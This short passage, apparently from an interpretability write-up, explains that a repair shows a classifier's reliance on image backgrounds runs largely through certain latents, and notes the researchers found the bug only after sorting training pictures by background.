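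The repair shows that much of the background's influence on the prediction passes through these latents. The researchers did not discover the bug this way, however, because they had to sort the training pictures by background first.
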